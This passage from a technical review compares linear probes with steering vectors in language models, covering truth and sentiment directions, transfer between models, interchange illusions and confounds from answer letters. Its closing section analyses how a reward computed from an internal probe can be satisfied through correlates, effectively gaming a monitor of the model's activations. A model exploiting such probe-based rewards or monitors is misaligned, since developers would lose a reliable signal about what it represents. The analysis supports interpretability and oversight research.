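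The 0.22 for Llama overstates the gap between reading and steering, because with matched texts the best probe is at 32τ, not τ. The 1.30 for truth in Gemma is also misleading. The direction at τ looks strong relative to the mean difference mainly because matching the texts meant removing an instruction from the steering prompt, which cut the mean difference's effect by two thirds.

Sadeghi and Becker didn't test trained logistic probes, whose directions may not be in their series. They fitted and tested all the truth directions on TruthfulQA, so the results for truth may partly reflect features of that dataset.

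### Steering towards "I don't know"

For a third concept, Sadeghi and Becker used 4,000 trivia questions and let the models reply "I don't know". They computed a mean-difference direction between questions that a model never answered correctly in six attempts and questions that it answered correctly at least once. Since the models declined most of the questions, this direction mainly separates questions they decline from ones they get right.

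Steering along this direction turned many uncertain errors, which the model rarely repeated when asked again, into "I don't know". The share of these questions that the model declined to answer rose by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. For errors that the model kept repeating, the share rose by only 5, 4 and 2 points.

Sadeghi and Becker expected the best probe's direction to produce fewer refusals to answer than the mean difference when both caused equal disturbance. This held only in Llama, where the probe's direction raised the share of refusals on uncertain errors by 32 percentage points, compared with 44 for the mean difference. In Qwen and Gemma, the two directions did about equally well. A large gap between reading and steering therefore does not always appear, even within the same three models.

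### Carrying a direction into another model

Probes and steering directions also convert differently between models. Suppose that multiplying an activation of model A by a matrix M and adding a constant vector gives approximately the corresponding activation of model B. A steering vector δ in A then becomes Mδ in B. Converting a probe with weights w from A to B requires a matrix N that maps an activation h of B back to A. The probe's readout is then w · Nh, which equals (Nᵀw) · h, so its weights in B are Nᵀw.

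Sadeghi and Becker fitted these matrices on neutral text and moved directions for truth and sentiment between all pairs of models. A transferred probe kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. A transferred mean difference kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect of the target's own mean difference. This share was lower than the probe's in 11 of 12 cases. Probes moved into Gemma with the rule for pushes lost nearly all their predictive value.

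The comparison is biased towards the probes, because AUROC can't exceed 1 and changes little near that limit. When Sadeghi and Becker measured separation in standard deviations, the probes kept 65% to 79% of it and did better than the steering directions in 9 of the 12 cases. By the thresholds they set in advance, 9 of the 12 cases were inconclusive. The matrices fit the concept texts less well than neutral text, which could explain some of the loss in steering.

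### Does the angle between two directions predict steering?

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports angles between probe and steering directions of about 0° for output format and 83° for hallucination in Gemma 2 2B. But how the researchers built the directions matters a great deal, so the angle alone may not show whether a probe will steer.

The format experiment concerned whether the model wraps JSON data in code-block markers. The direction was the model's output vector for an opening brace minus its output vector for the code marker. Readouts along this direction separated the two formats, and pushing along it removed the markers from every answer. The same vector was used for reading and steering, so the angle between the two directions is 0° by construction. A direction computed from the activations for the two formats was nearly perpendicular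 to this vector.

For hallucination, they asked about invented places, such as the capital of Norlandia. A linear probe separated real from invented entities perfectly from layer 5 onwards, but the model still made up answers about 70% of the time. The 83° isn't the angle between this probe and a direction that they selected for its effect on behaviour. Both directions come from hand-picked lists of words:

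- **Detection:** the average output vector of "I", "Unfortunately", "There", "It" and "This", minus that of "The", "In", "Paris", "Tokyo" and "1".
- **Control:** the average output vector of "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I", minus that of "The", "Yes", "is" and "It".

The cosine similarity of these directions was 0.12. Galeone and colleagues regard this as a weak but real alignment because it was between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models, well above the 0.02 expected by chance. But the lists share words. "I" and "The" appear on the same side of both lists and "It" on opposite sides. If all the output vectors had equal length and were at right angles to one another, the overlap alone would give

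(1/5)(1/4)(1 + 1 − 1) / √(0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.11.

Real output vectors aren't at right angles, but the calculation shows that the choice of words could produce most of the reported alignment. That choice could also explain why the value hardly varies between models.

The detection direction also steered better than an angle of 83° suggests. Pushing along it reduced made-up answers from about 70% to 40%. In a small test on 20 invented entities, the model declined to answer 60% of the time without a push, 85% when pushed along the detection direction and 80% when pushed along the part of the control direction at right angles to it. Galeone and colleagues then turned the detection direction 15° towards the control direction. Pushing along this rotated direction raised refusals from 40% to 73% on new questions with obviously invented names, and from 13% to 60% on subtler inventions. They compared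 it only with no push, so it is unclear whether the rotation helped.

The mean difference between activations for real and invented entities also separated the two perfectly, but it was worse for steering, since pushing along it made the model invent more answers. This is a clear exception to the pattern Sadeghi and Becker found. It may be because the questions about real and invented entities also differed in other ways, all of which the mean difference includes.

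Galeone and colleagues conclude that the cosine doesn't predict whether a direction will steer. In Llama 3.2 1B, the cosine was similarly low at 0.20, yet the model declined every question about an invented entity without steering. They suggest checking whether the control direction also reads the concept. In a comparison of only two behaviours, the control direction read format almost perfectly, but its AUROC for hallucination was only about 0.7.

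### Signals that no fixed push could use

Some concepts may have no good steering direction. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) studies medical exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B sometimes gets wrong after a long chain of reasoning. The paper calls a wrong answer "overthinking" if the model answered the same question correctly in at least six of ten attempts.

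A probe distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy. This is modest, because always guessing "other" would score 66.7%, and the AUROC was 0.67. A probe separating overthinking from correct answers did better, at 81.5%. Liu then tried 29 ways of steering the model along fixed directions, including mean differences, probe weights and several directions at once. None reliably raised the model's accuracy on 1,273 test questions. One typical method changed it by −0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.8 to +2.4.

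In three runs that Liu examined closely, the pushes changed 38% to 56% of the answers, mostly for the worse. Pushing every question towards correct answers along the direction shared by all kinds of error lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. Removing the overthinking direction lowered it by 3.6 points, while removing random directions had almost no effect. Liu suggests that the direction overlaps with ones the model needs for the task.

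I think another, simpler obstacle is that the correct option differs between questions, so adding the same vector every time can't direct the model to the right one. In Liu's runs, the answers drifted towards a single option. The probe also reads the activation at the end of a finished answer, and a probe at the end of the question scored only 54.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Much of what the first probe reads may therefore be a result of the failed reasoning, and changing it wouldn't necessarily fix that reasoning.

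An edit that depends on the activation could avoid the first obstacle. Liu trained a small neural network to make such edits, which corrected 140 wrong answers and spoiled 104 correct ones, raising accuracy by 2.8 points. The probe was also useful without steering, because the model could decline to answer when the probe's output suggested an error.

Liu also describes AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues that compares methods for detecting and steering towards concepts in Gemma 2 models. Mean-difference probes were the best detectors, but prompting the model steered better than any method that edits activations. The detection result seems to conflict with Sadeghi and Becker's finding that mean differences read poorly. However, AxBench scores every token in a text and keeps the highest readout, while Sadeghi and Becker read only the last token. When they tried AxBench's scoring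 method with their own directions, the AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.10. The best direction for reading may therefore depend on which tokens are read.

### Steering where the answer isn't readable

A direction can also steer well but read badly. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) looked for such cases across 12 tasks in six models. He used *function vectors*, which make a model perform a task without worked examples in the prompt. To get one for naming capitals, for instance, he subtracted the average activation after 15 incorrect examples from the average after 15 correct ones.

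He tested whether the answer was readable using the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output step to an activation from an earlier layer. He counted reading as successful if the answer's first token was among the ten most probable in over 10% of cases, and steering as successful if it gave the right answer in over 10% of cases. Both succeeded in 58 of 72 combinations of task and model, only steering in 10, only reading in 3, and neither in 1. For capitals in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, steering gave the right answer 88% of the time, but the lens found the capital in at most 5.6% of cases.

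This evidence is weaker than it looks. Nadaf counted steering as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the next few tokens, but checked the lens only for the answer's first token at one position. The lens scored best on capitals at the last layer, where its output is the model's own next-token prediction. A score of 5.6% there suggests that the unsteered model seldom predicted the capital, so there may have been no answer for the lens to detect. Moreover, the function vector probably encodes which task to do, while the lens was used to detect the answer. A probe trained to detect the task might have read the relevant variable easily, but Nadaf didn't test one.

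Gemma-3-12B is a better example. In Sadeghi and Becker's main experiment, its mean difference for truth had an AUROC of only 0.60, yet pushing along it raised the true answer's log probability relative to the best false one by 0.56. They think most of this mean difference lies along directions that neither carry the concept nor affect the answer. Variation along those directions makes the readout less accurate, but pushing along them interferes little with steering.

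### When would the two directions coincide?

As in the earlier worked examples, a small push v changes the answer by about r · v, where r is the answer's sensitivity to the activation. The disturbance to neutral text is about ½vᵀGv, where the matrix G records how strongly the model's predictions respond to pushes in each direction. Finding the push with the largest effect for a given disturbance is the same calculation that gave Fisher's discriminant. If G has an inverse, the results are

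best push = G⁻¹r, best probe = Σ⁻¹Δμ.

The later layers determine G and r but not Σ and Δμ, so the two directions coincide only if those layers happen to respond in a way that matches Σ and Δμ. r can change with the prompt and the layer, which may be why the best steering direction did too. At the last step of a language model, G is the covariance of the word vectors, weighted by the model's predictions. The best steering direction then has the same form as the one Park, Choe and Veitch derived.

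*The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) mathematically derives a link between reading and steering in robot controllers that turn camera images and instructions into movements. The goal is to predict and influence future quantities, such as the height of an object after the robot has moved it. In this theory, the weights that predict such a quantity depend on the planned movement and the direction for steering it depends on the current state, whereas an ordinary probe or steering vector uses one fixed direction.

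They model the controller as choosing a movement u with a probability proportional to exp(h · S(u)), where h is the activation and S(u) lists features of the movement. Suppose the quantity of interest is a weighted sum of these features, v · S(u). Pushing h along v then changes its expected value at a rate equal to

variance of v · S(u),

which is never negative, so the push can't lower the expected value. If C is the covariance of the features, then r = Cv and, for disturbance measured in the same situation, G = C. The best push G⁻¹r is then v itself. However, v reads the movement, not the activation, so this doesn't show that a probe fitted to activations would steer.

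Jeong and colleagues note that modern robot controllers don't naturally have this form. They report that linear probing and steering remained competitive with more flexible nonlinear methods in OpenVLA-OFT, a pretrained controller. This supports using linear methods but doesn't establish whether the best direction for probing is also the best for steering.

The formulas don't explain why steering so often favours the mean difference, since G⁻¹r could point anywhere. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) used 36 sets of questions about behaviour and personality to steer Llama 2 7B Chat along mean differences. Steering was more reliable for behaviours whose positive and negative examples were better separated along the mean difference, and also when the differences between individual pairs of examples pointed in similar directions. These results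 suggest that a mean difference may work well when the examples differ consistently in one respect, and badly when it averages over many unrelated differences, as it may have done for Galeone and colleagues' invented places.

So far, the preference for directions near the mean difference has appeared in a few models of up to 13 billion parameters, and the advantage of those directions nearly vanished in Marks and Tegmark's 70-billion-parameter model. Sadeghi and Becker's ordering of the best probe and the best push is the most consistent result, but it covers only truth and sentiment. Steering with the probe's direction reduced the steering effect by anywhere from almost nothing to about 80%, and neither the AUROC nor the angle between the directions reliably predicted the loss.

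## If pushing along a direction changes behaviour, is it the concept's direction?

Successful steering shows that a direction affects the network's behaviour, which a probe score alone can't establish. But the effect may come from something other than the concept. In the invented network, pushing along *y* turned every answer to TRUE, although *y* only recorded earlier answers in the prompt. In LLaMA-2-13B, a direction fitted to probable text moved answers towards TRUE more than some truth directions did.

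### A correlate that the network also uses

A language model tends to give correct answers more probability than wrong ones, so a direction fitted to separate the two may track the model's own answer probability. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that many supposed directions for correctness, safety and bias track this probability. The paper defines an answer's *basin mass* as the total probability of all the texts that give that answer.

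To test the idea, they trained probes on pairs of a correct and a wrong answer to the same question. The correct answers had much more mass than the wrong ones in one training set and less in the other. The correct answer was the positive example in both sets, so a probe that read correctness should have learned much the same thing from either.

They then used each probe to choose answers to the same held-out questions, in four models and on three benchmarks. As a baseline, they chose the answer with the highest average log probability per token. Probes from the first set beat this baseline in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and probes from the second set did worse in all 12.

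Probes could learn to choose correct answers even when trained only on wrong ones. Yu and colleagues used pairs of wrong answers, with the more probable one as the positive example. On school science questions, such a probe for Qwen2.5-7B chose the correct answer 78% of the time, against 50% for the baseline. The baseline is weak, though. The training labels came from the model's preferences among lettered options, which may be more accurate than the log probability of the full answer.

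In one steering experiment, researchers averaged the differences between Gemma-3-4B's activations for correct and wrong answers, then added the resulting vector to the model's activations. This favoured whichever answer already had more probability, even when that answer was wrong. The vector therefore seems to strengthen the model's existing preference. On a benchmark where the model is mostly right, such a vector would look like a direction for correctness.

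These results don't rule out a direction for what the model takes to be true. If the model gives a wrong answer more probability because it is mistaken, a direction for its beliefs would reverse too. To separate belief from answer probability, researchers need cases in which the model's answers go against its information, such as when a prompt tells it to lie. *Decodability is Not Causality* used such prompts with Gemma-2-9B. The model's answers were right only 40% of the time, but a truth probe separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, so the probe must read something besides the probability of the answer.

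### Many pushes with the same effect

Even when a push has exactly the intended effect, other pushes may have the same one. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, show why. Let o be the list of scores that the model gives to all possible next tokens, and let the matrix J record how each score responds to a small change in each entry of the activation. For a push αv,

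o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv.

Now take a vector v₀ with Jv₀ = 0. Adding any multiple β of it to v makes no difference to the scores, because

J(v + βv₀) = Jv + βJv₀ = Jv.

The vectors v₀ with this property form the *null space* of J, which has d − rank(J) dimensions when activations have d entries. If the rank is below d, infinitely many directions have the same first-order effect on the model's output, so measuring that effect can't single one out.

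The algebra is sound, but it isn't clear that real models have a large null space. J has tens of thousands of rows, one per token, and only a few thousand columns, so its rank could equal d. J also changes with the prompt, and v₀ stays undetectable only if it lies in the null space for every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the size of the null space from the covariance of activations on 200 prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, they find appreciable variation in about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. But 200 prompts can't produce a covariance matrix with a rank above 199, whatever the model. The covariance also shows where activations vary naturally, which may not be where pushes have an effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't verified that the two coincide.

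One of their own tests suggests that the null space is smaller. They took steering vectors for five traits, such as formality and sentiment, and added to each a random vector of the same length at right angles to it. If the random vectors lay in the null space, adding them would leave the next-token scores unchanged, but it shifted the scores by 54% to 105% as much as the steering vectors had.

They stress that this shift was only 0.47 to 0.73 times the difference between steering along v and steering along an unrelated random vector. Geometry explains much of that. Two vectors of equal length at right angles are √2 times that length apart, so we would expect a ratio of 1/√2, or about 0.71, even if the scores responded equally to every direction. In Qwen2.5-3B, the five ratios lie between 0.67 and 0.73.

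The argument is much stronger for a single behaviour. If r is the sensitivity of one score, such as the log odds of TRUE against FALSE, a small push v changes that score by r · v. Adding any vector at right angles to r leaves this change the same, so d − 1 dimensions of the push are free. In the invented network, r is (2, 0, 1, 0), so raising *t* by 2 has the same effect on 2*t* + *y* as raising *y* by 4, with or without a change in *p*. A researcher who measures only the answer can't tell these pushes apart.

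Venkatesh and Kurapath also scored the generated text for each trait. Adding random vectors of length one at right angles to v changed the scores by an average of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, which they treat as negligible. But if v is much longer than one, the added vector is only a slight change. In a test across different kinds of prompts, the difference reached about 0.7 standard deviations for truthfulness and agreeableness.

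Each additional prompt or behaviour supplies another r and leaves fewer pushes that researchers can't tell apart. Researchers can also check which of these resembles the change that occurs naturally when the concept changes. Interchange interventions use information about this natural change.

### A swap that opens an unused pathway

Interchanges can also mislead. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange, Geiger and Nanda (2024) construct a direction from two parts. One part varies with the concept but doesn't affect the output. The other, which they call *dormant*, affects the output but doesn't vary with the concept. A swap along the combined direction turns variation in the first part into a change in the second.

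For example, suppose that in the invented network *p*, the probability of the text, is +4 or −4 instead of +1 or −1. We swap components along the diagonal, the direction halfway between *p* and *y*. Suppose the base is an improbable false statement and the source is a probable true one with the same *y*. Their components along the diagonal differ by 8/√2, so replacing the base's component with the source's raises both *p* and *y* by 4. The base's 2*t* + *y* therefore rises from −3 or −1 to 1 or 3, and the answer flips to TRUE.

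Swapping along the diagonal flips the answer because it converts a difference in *p* into a value of *y* that the network never produces. The flip therefore doesn't show that the diagonal carries truth. Swapping *p* alone changes no answers, since the network doesn't use it. Swapping *y* alone or both numbers in full also changes none.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to study GPT-2 small on sentences where the model has to work out which of two people receives something. They found a direction inside one feed-forward block, a part of the network that processes each token separately. Swapping the block's activity along this direction strongly affected which name the model predicted, but swapping all of the block's activity had little effect. When they removed the part of the direction that later weights map to zero, the effect largely disappeared.

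Wu and co-authors (2024), who include developers of DAS, replied that intuitive explanations can also meet this definition of an illusion. They attributed the examples found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

A simple case shows how a reasonable explanation could fail the test. Suppose one number in the activation holds *x*, another holds −*x*, and the next layer adds them. The first number encodes *x*, and changing it alone changes the sum. But its direction, (1, 0), is half of (1, −1) plus half of (1, 1). The activation varies only along (1, −1), which has no effect on the sum. The change in the sum comes entirely from the (1, 1) part, along which the activation never varies.

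Here, changing a single copy of *x* and changing the input give different answers about whether the network uses *x*. Swapping the entire activation is therefore a useful comparison, but a null result from it isn't decisive. Researchers can also check whether the swap pushes values in later layers outside their normal range, as it does for *y*.

### Steering towards a letter

A direction can also reflect the format of the answers. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked four models whether a behaviour was taboo (option A), normal (B) or expected (C) in a given situation. They computed mean differences between situations with different labels, using the activations just before the answer. At that point, a difference between "taboo" and "expected" is also a difference between being about to write A and being about to write C.

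They then kept each direction fixed and reassigned the letters. If A now means expected and B means taboo, a push from taboo towards expected should favour A over B if it follows the new meanings, or C over A if it follows the original letters. The table gives the change in log likelihood by new meaning and by original letter, averaged over models and pairs of labels, after subtracting the effect of random directions.

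| Meaning of A, B, C | Effect on the original letters | Effect on the intended labels |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

Most of the effect stayed with the letters, but some of it probably follows the labels. If a push affected only the letters, and the third letter's score stayed midway between the other two, the label effect would be about −1.5 in the second and third rows and zero in the last three. The measured values are all higher.

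Gao and colleagues also shuffled the lines on which the options appeared. The effect depended on the letter much more than on the line in three models, and somewhat more in Qwen2.5-7B. Replacing A, B and C with X, Y and Z, or with numbers, weakened the effect in every model.

Only 15.4% of the steering vector's squared length lay in a small set of directions to which the letters' scores are especially sensitive, but that component produced 96.3% of the vector's effect on the letters. Removing it didn't make the rest of the vector follow the labels any better. Steering with a direction computed at the end of the situation, before the options appear, had almost no effect on the letters.

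The result didn't hold in every test. When Gao and colleagues also varied the identifiers and line order, the push in Qwen followed the labels more than the letters. The push also followed the labels more in a test where the models had to call everyday actions bad, OK or good. But in that test, they steered at different, mostly earlier layers, and in the main experiment, the push followed the letters more only in later layers.

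Steering can affect multiple-choice and open-ended answers differently. In Llama-2 chat models, steering along a published refusal direction strongly shifted multiple-choice answers towards refusal. In open-ended answers, it changed the refusal score by −0.13, with an interval from −0.54 to +0.18. Steering along a sycophancy direction slightly reduced the multiple-choice sycophancy score but raised the open-ended one by 1.11.

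### What the usual checks can rule out

Steering tests whether a change along a direction is enough to change the behaviour (*sufficiency*), while ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on the component already there (*necessity*). In the invented network, the direction *y* is sufficient but not necessary. Conversely, Ding and Zhang's cause-and-effect direction accounted for most of a difference in output when ablated, but steering along it hardly changed the answers. Ablating a direction can also leave the behaviour unchanged because the network holds a second copy of the variable.

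A direction can pass both tests without carrying the concept, as the diagonal between *p* and *y* does. Pushing far enough along it raises *y* and turns every answer to TRUE. Ablating it replaces *y* with (*y* − *p*)/2. When *p* agrees with truth, this changes the answer for half the statements, assuming *y* is positive half the time. Overall, accuracy falls from 100% to 55%, even though the network ignores *p* and *y* has nothing to do with the statement's truth.

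Comparing a direction with random directions of equal length controls for the damage any push would do. Gao and colleagues subtracted the average effect of five random directions, and the effect on the letters remained large. The comparison can therefore show that a direction has more effect than random ones without showing what it represents. Random directions are also a weak control if they mostly fall where activations vary little. For part of their analysis, the team used random directions whose variation matched that of real activations.

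Another check is whether unrelated behaviour stays the same. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) gives an example where skipping this check distorts the result. BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, includes questions that the text leaves unresolved, so the correct answer is "unknown". Its score for these questions multiplies the bias among the model's other answers by how often the model gives such an answer at all:

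score = (share answered) × (2 × share of answers that fit the stereotype − 1).

Suppose a model answers half the questions and 70% of those answers fit the stereotype. Its score is 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.20. If steering makes it answer only a quarter of the questions, the score falls to 0.10 even though 70% of its answers still fit the stereotype. Measuring the answer rate separately would reveal this, as would counting "unknown" replies to questions that the text answers.

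Such tests cover only the behaviours that researchers measure, and a correlate can have equally narrow effects. For example, pushing a model towards the letter C might not change its essays or arithmetic.

Reversing the correlate in half of the training pairs tests more directly what the direction represents. Negation reversed it in Bürger and colleagues' data. Averaging the mean differences between true and false statements for the plain and negated sets left only the general truth direction. Subtracting the negated set's mean difference from the plain set's and halving the result gives the correlate's contribution.

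If the correlate dominates, the two mean differences point in nearly opposite directions. Yu and colleagues saw this when they compared vectors from pairs where the correct answer had more mass with vectors from pairs where it had less. But they made the comparison in a two-dimensional projection fitted to the same differences, which can exaggerate the reversal.

Answer letters are easy to balance. Gao and colleagues describe averaging the directions computed under all six assignments of letters to labels. Each label then has each letter equally often, so the letters cancel. This assumes that the label and the letter contribute separately to the activation, and it works only for correlates that someone has identified and can reverse.

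### Auditing what a probe reads

Researchers can look for unknown correlates by tracing what contributes to a probe's readout. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) replace the network's feed-forward blocks with a model that represents their outputs as sums of a few features. They then trace these features' contributions backwards from the probe's readout. Earlier work usually traced contributions to the next token's score.

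In Gemma-2-2B, two first-layer features accounted for much of the toxicity readout. One responded to expletives and slurs, the other to insults about mental capacity. For sentiment, the most informative feature was about equally active on positive and negative reviews, so it seemed to detect that the text was a review. For truthfulness, one of the main features responded to place names, and another to proper names and academic institutions.

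These findings suggest what to test next, but they don't show which features are correlates. The truthfulness data include claims about cities and countries, and a network has to process the place names to judge those claims, so a feature for place names may be a necessary input. For toxicity, a useful test would be a report that quotes a slur without endorsing it.

Palit and colleagues also removed features that fed the readout but not the next token. The average toxicity readout fell from 102.5 to 41.3, and the predicted token never changed. Removing features that fed only the next token always changed the token but hardly moved the readout. They conclude that representing a concept and producing the output rely on separate pathways. But this result was likely because they selected features that contributed to one quantity and not the other. The next token may also have little to do with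 toxicity, so the test doesn't show whether the model would use the toxicity information when asked to judge the text.

The separation was weaker for truthfulness. Removing the features that fed only the readout lowered the readout from 41.9 to 29.8 and changed the next token in 25% of cases. Removing the features that fed both the readout and the next-token prediction lowered the readout to 2.9 and changed the token in 67% of cases. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the features that fed only the readout barely changed the truthfulness readout, so the tracing may have missed what the probe relied on.

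*Decodability is Not Causality* ranks sparse-autoencoder features in two ways to find the parts of its truth probe that affect the model's answers. One ranking uses how closely a feature aligns with the probe's direction, and the other uses how sensitive the choice between TRUE and FALSE is to the feature. The top 200 features in each ranking have only 22 in common. The ablations that follow use Gemma-2-9B, instructed to answer incorrectly.

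| Removed from the activation | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features high on both lists | 12.1% |
| The 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

The direction affects the answers. The most aligned features have a smaller effect even though they are active. Removing them took away more than twice as much of the activation's length as removing the 16 features high on both lists.

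The paper describes the 12.1% as two thirds of the direction's effect, which is misleading because the two ablations may change different answers. Removing a feature also removes more than its component along the probe's direction. Ablating 96 features that were high on both lists changed 31% of the answers, more than ablating the whole direction did, and ablating 126 changed only 10%.

Another method ranked features by their contribution to the readout, which depends on each feature's activity as well as its alignment. Removing the top 16 features changed 17.6% of the answers, although the ranking used no information about the model's output. The probe therefore contained more information about what the model uses than was apparent from its weights alone.

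This audit covers one layer of one model, and the effect varied widely by topic. Removing the 16 features high on both lists changed 24% of answers about Spanish translations and none about classes of animals. The paper left out logistic regression probes because their most important features depended on the penalty used in fitting. Every probe classified at least 98% of its training examples correctly, but only about 4 of the top 30 features under the strongest penalty matched those of the probe fitted without a penalty.

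## What does a reward computed from a probe pay for?

When a probe that reads a correlate is used only to monitor a network, it makes errors on inputs where the correlate and the concept differ. Using the readout as a reward makes the problem worse, because training favours whatever raises the reward, and the network can learn to produce such inputs. How strongly training favours the correlate depends on the probe's weights and on how the readout is used in training.

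### What one unit of each variable earns

Suppose the activation is a sum of variables zⱼ, each multiplied by its pattern aⱼ, plus noise:

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + noise.

If the reward is the readout w · h + b, raising zⱼ by one unit while the other variables stay the same changes the reward by

marginal reward of zⱼ = w · aⱼ.

This formula does not depend on whether zⱼ is the concept or whether the network uses it. Developers often convert the readout to a probability, which multiplies all the marginal rewards by the same factor and leaves their ratios unchanged.

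The table applies this to the two worked examples from the comparison of probe formulas. In case A, familiarity is independent of truth, but its pattern overlaps with truth's. In case B, association correlates with truth in the probe's data, but its pattern is orthogonal to truth's. The last column gives the increase in familiarity or association, in standard deviations, that would raise a false statement's reward as much as making it true would.

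| Case | Probe | Truth earns | Other feature earns | Ratio | Rise that offsets a falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mean difference | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.8 |
| A | Covariance-adjusted | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 3.0 |
| B | Mean difference | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| B | Covariance-adjusted | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 2.5 |

The mean-difference direction often steers better, but in both cases it is easier to satisfy with a correlate. This result comes from a calculation with invented numbers, not from an experiment.

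Case A is more surprising, because steering along its mean difference, (1, 0), changed truth and left familiarity alone. Steering adds (1, 0) to the activation, and this vector is exactly truth's pattern. But a reward computed from the probe depends on the activation's first entry, which also contains some familiarity. Steering along the adjusted probe disturbs familiarity, but the probe's readout cancels most of familiarity's contribution.

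The adjusted probe can also reward association more than truth, which happens when the correlate varies less within each class than the concept does. If the second entry in case B had a within-class variance of 0.25 instead of 5, the adjusted probe would be (1, 4) and would reward association four times as much as truth.

A developer who knew about familiarity could use the weights (1, −0.75), which remove its effect on the reward. This readout separates true from false statements by 0.80 standard deviations, barely less than the adjusted probe's 0.84. Fitting for accuracy alone would not produce these weights, because leaving in a little of familiarity's effect reduces noise enough to improve accuracy.

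### Choosing the best of sixteen answers

Marginal rewards are only half of the calculation, because some variables have more room to rise than others. Suppose a developer samples 16 answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest readout. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If all the variables are jointly normal, the expected gain in each one is

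gain in zⱼ = 1.77 × covariance of zⱼ with the reward / standard deviation of the reward.

Suppose case B's probes are applied to candidate answers among which the concept is a graded quantity with a standard deviation of 0.5. Association varies independently of the concept with a standard deviation of 2, and there is no noise. The mean-difference probe's readout then has a variance of 0.25 + 4 = 4.25, and 94% of this comes from association. Choosing the answer with the highest readout is therefore nearly the same as choosing the one with the most association.

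| Probe for choosing the answer | Gain in the concept | Gain in association |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.21 | 3.4 |
| Covariance-adjusted | 0.69 | 2.2 |
| Concept alone | 0.88 | 0 |

The adjusted probe raises the concept by 0.22 with two candidates, slightly more than the mean difference does with 16. But even the adjusted probe raises association by more than a standard deviation.

In general, each variable increases in proportion to its covariance with the reward. For independent variables, this covariance is the marginal reward multiplied by the variable's variance. A correlate with a small marginal reward can therefore increase more than the concept if it varies enough. A variable that has no marginal reward can also increase if it varies together with one that does.

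An idealised form of gradual training follows the same rule. If training multiplies the probability of each output by exp(β × reward), then as β increases, the average of every variable changes at a rate equal to its current covariance with the reward. This is the covariance among the outputs the model now produces, which may differ from the covariance in the data used to fit the probe.

### Three routes from the reward to the network

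A reward can act on a network in several ways, and they differ in what can move.

A developer can use the reward to choose among outputs, sampling several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward, as in the calculation above. The network's weights stay the same, so a given text always produces the same activations. The chosen answer can differ from the average one, but only within the range of what the model already writes.

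Policy-gradient training is a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write the ones that scored well. Prasad and colleagues compute the scores by running the text through a frozen copy of the original model and applying probes to the copy's activations. Over many updates, the trained model can start to write texts that the original would almost never have produced. The trained model's own activations may also change, but those changes affect the score only if they change the text.

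A developer can add the probe's readout to the training objective and differentiate through it. The gradient of the readout w · h with respect to the activation h is w, the probe's weight vector, so training pushes the activation along w. This works like steering, except that training stores the change in the network's own weights. The reward can rise without any change in the text the network produces.

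| Route | Text | Scored activations, for a fixed text | Directions the network doesn't use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among outputs | Moves within the model's existing range | Fixed | Move only if the text moves them |
| Policy gradient, frozen copy | Moves, and can leave that range | Fixed | Move only if the text moves them |
| Gradients through the readout | Can move, but needn't | Move | Move directly |

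Prasad and colleagues credit the frozen copy with making the student learn tokens that score well instead of activations that do. But a policy gradient treats the score as a plain number, so no gradient reaches the activations through the probe, even when the probe reads the trained model itself. Freezing separately guarantees that the same text always gets the same score. Without freezing, the trained model's activations could drift until some texts scored higher for no good reason, and later updates would reinforce those texts.

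Neither protection stops the model from earning reward with a correlate. If the probe read *p*, a reward computed from it on a frozen copy of the invented network would still favor probable sentences.

The routes are also sensitive to different faults in a probe. In an earlier invented example, a regression probe gave a weight of 0.25 to a direction that the network used, which had a variance of 4, and a weight of about 1.1 to an unused direction with a standard deviation of only 0.01. When a developer chooses among outputs, the shift in the activation along each direction depends on the probe's weight times the variance, which is 1 for the used direction and about 0.0001 for the unused one. A gradient step on the activation ignores variance and moves it in proportion to the probe's weights, so it moves over four times as far along the unused direction. In practice, gradients change the network's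 weights, so the movement also depends on which activations the network can produce. A penalty for changing the model's predictions wouldn't limit movement along the unused direction, because that movement doesn't change them.

*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a March 2026 essay in favour of training on internal readouts, acknowledges this problem. It argues that gradient descent can rotate one representation slightly far more easily than it can rebuild the many circuits behind a behaviour. In the discussion below the essay, its author ranks gradients through the probe as the worst option, a reward from a probe on the model being trained as better, and a reward from a frozen copy as better still.

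### Which kind of Goodhart effect?

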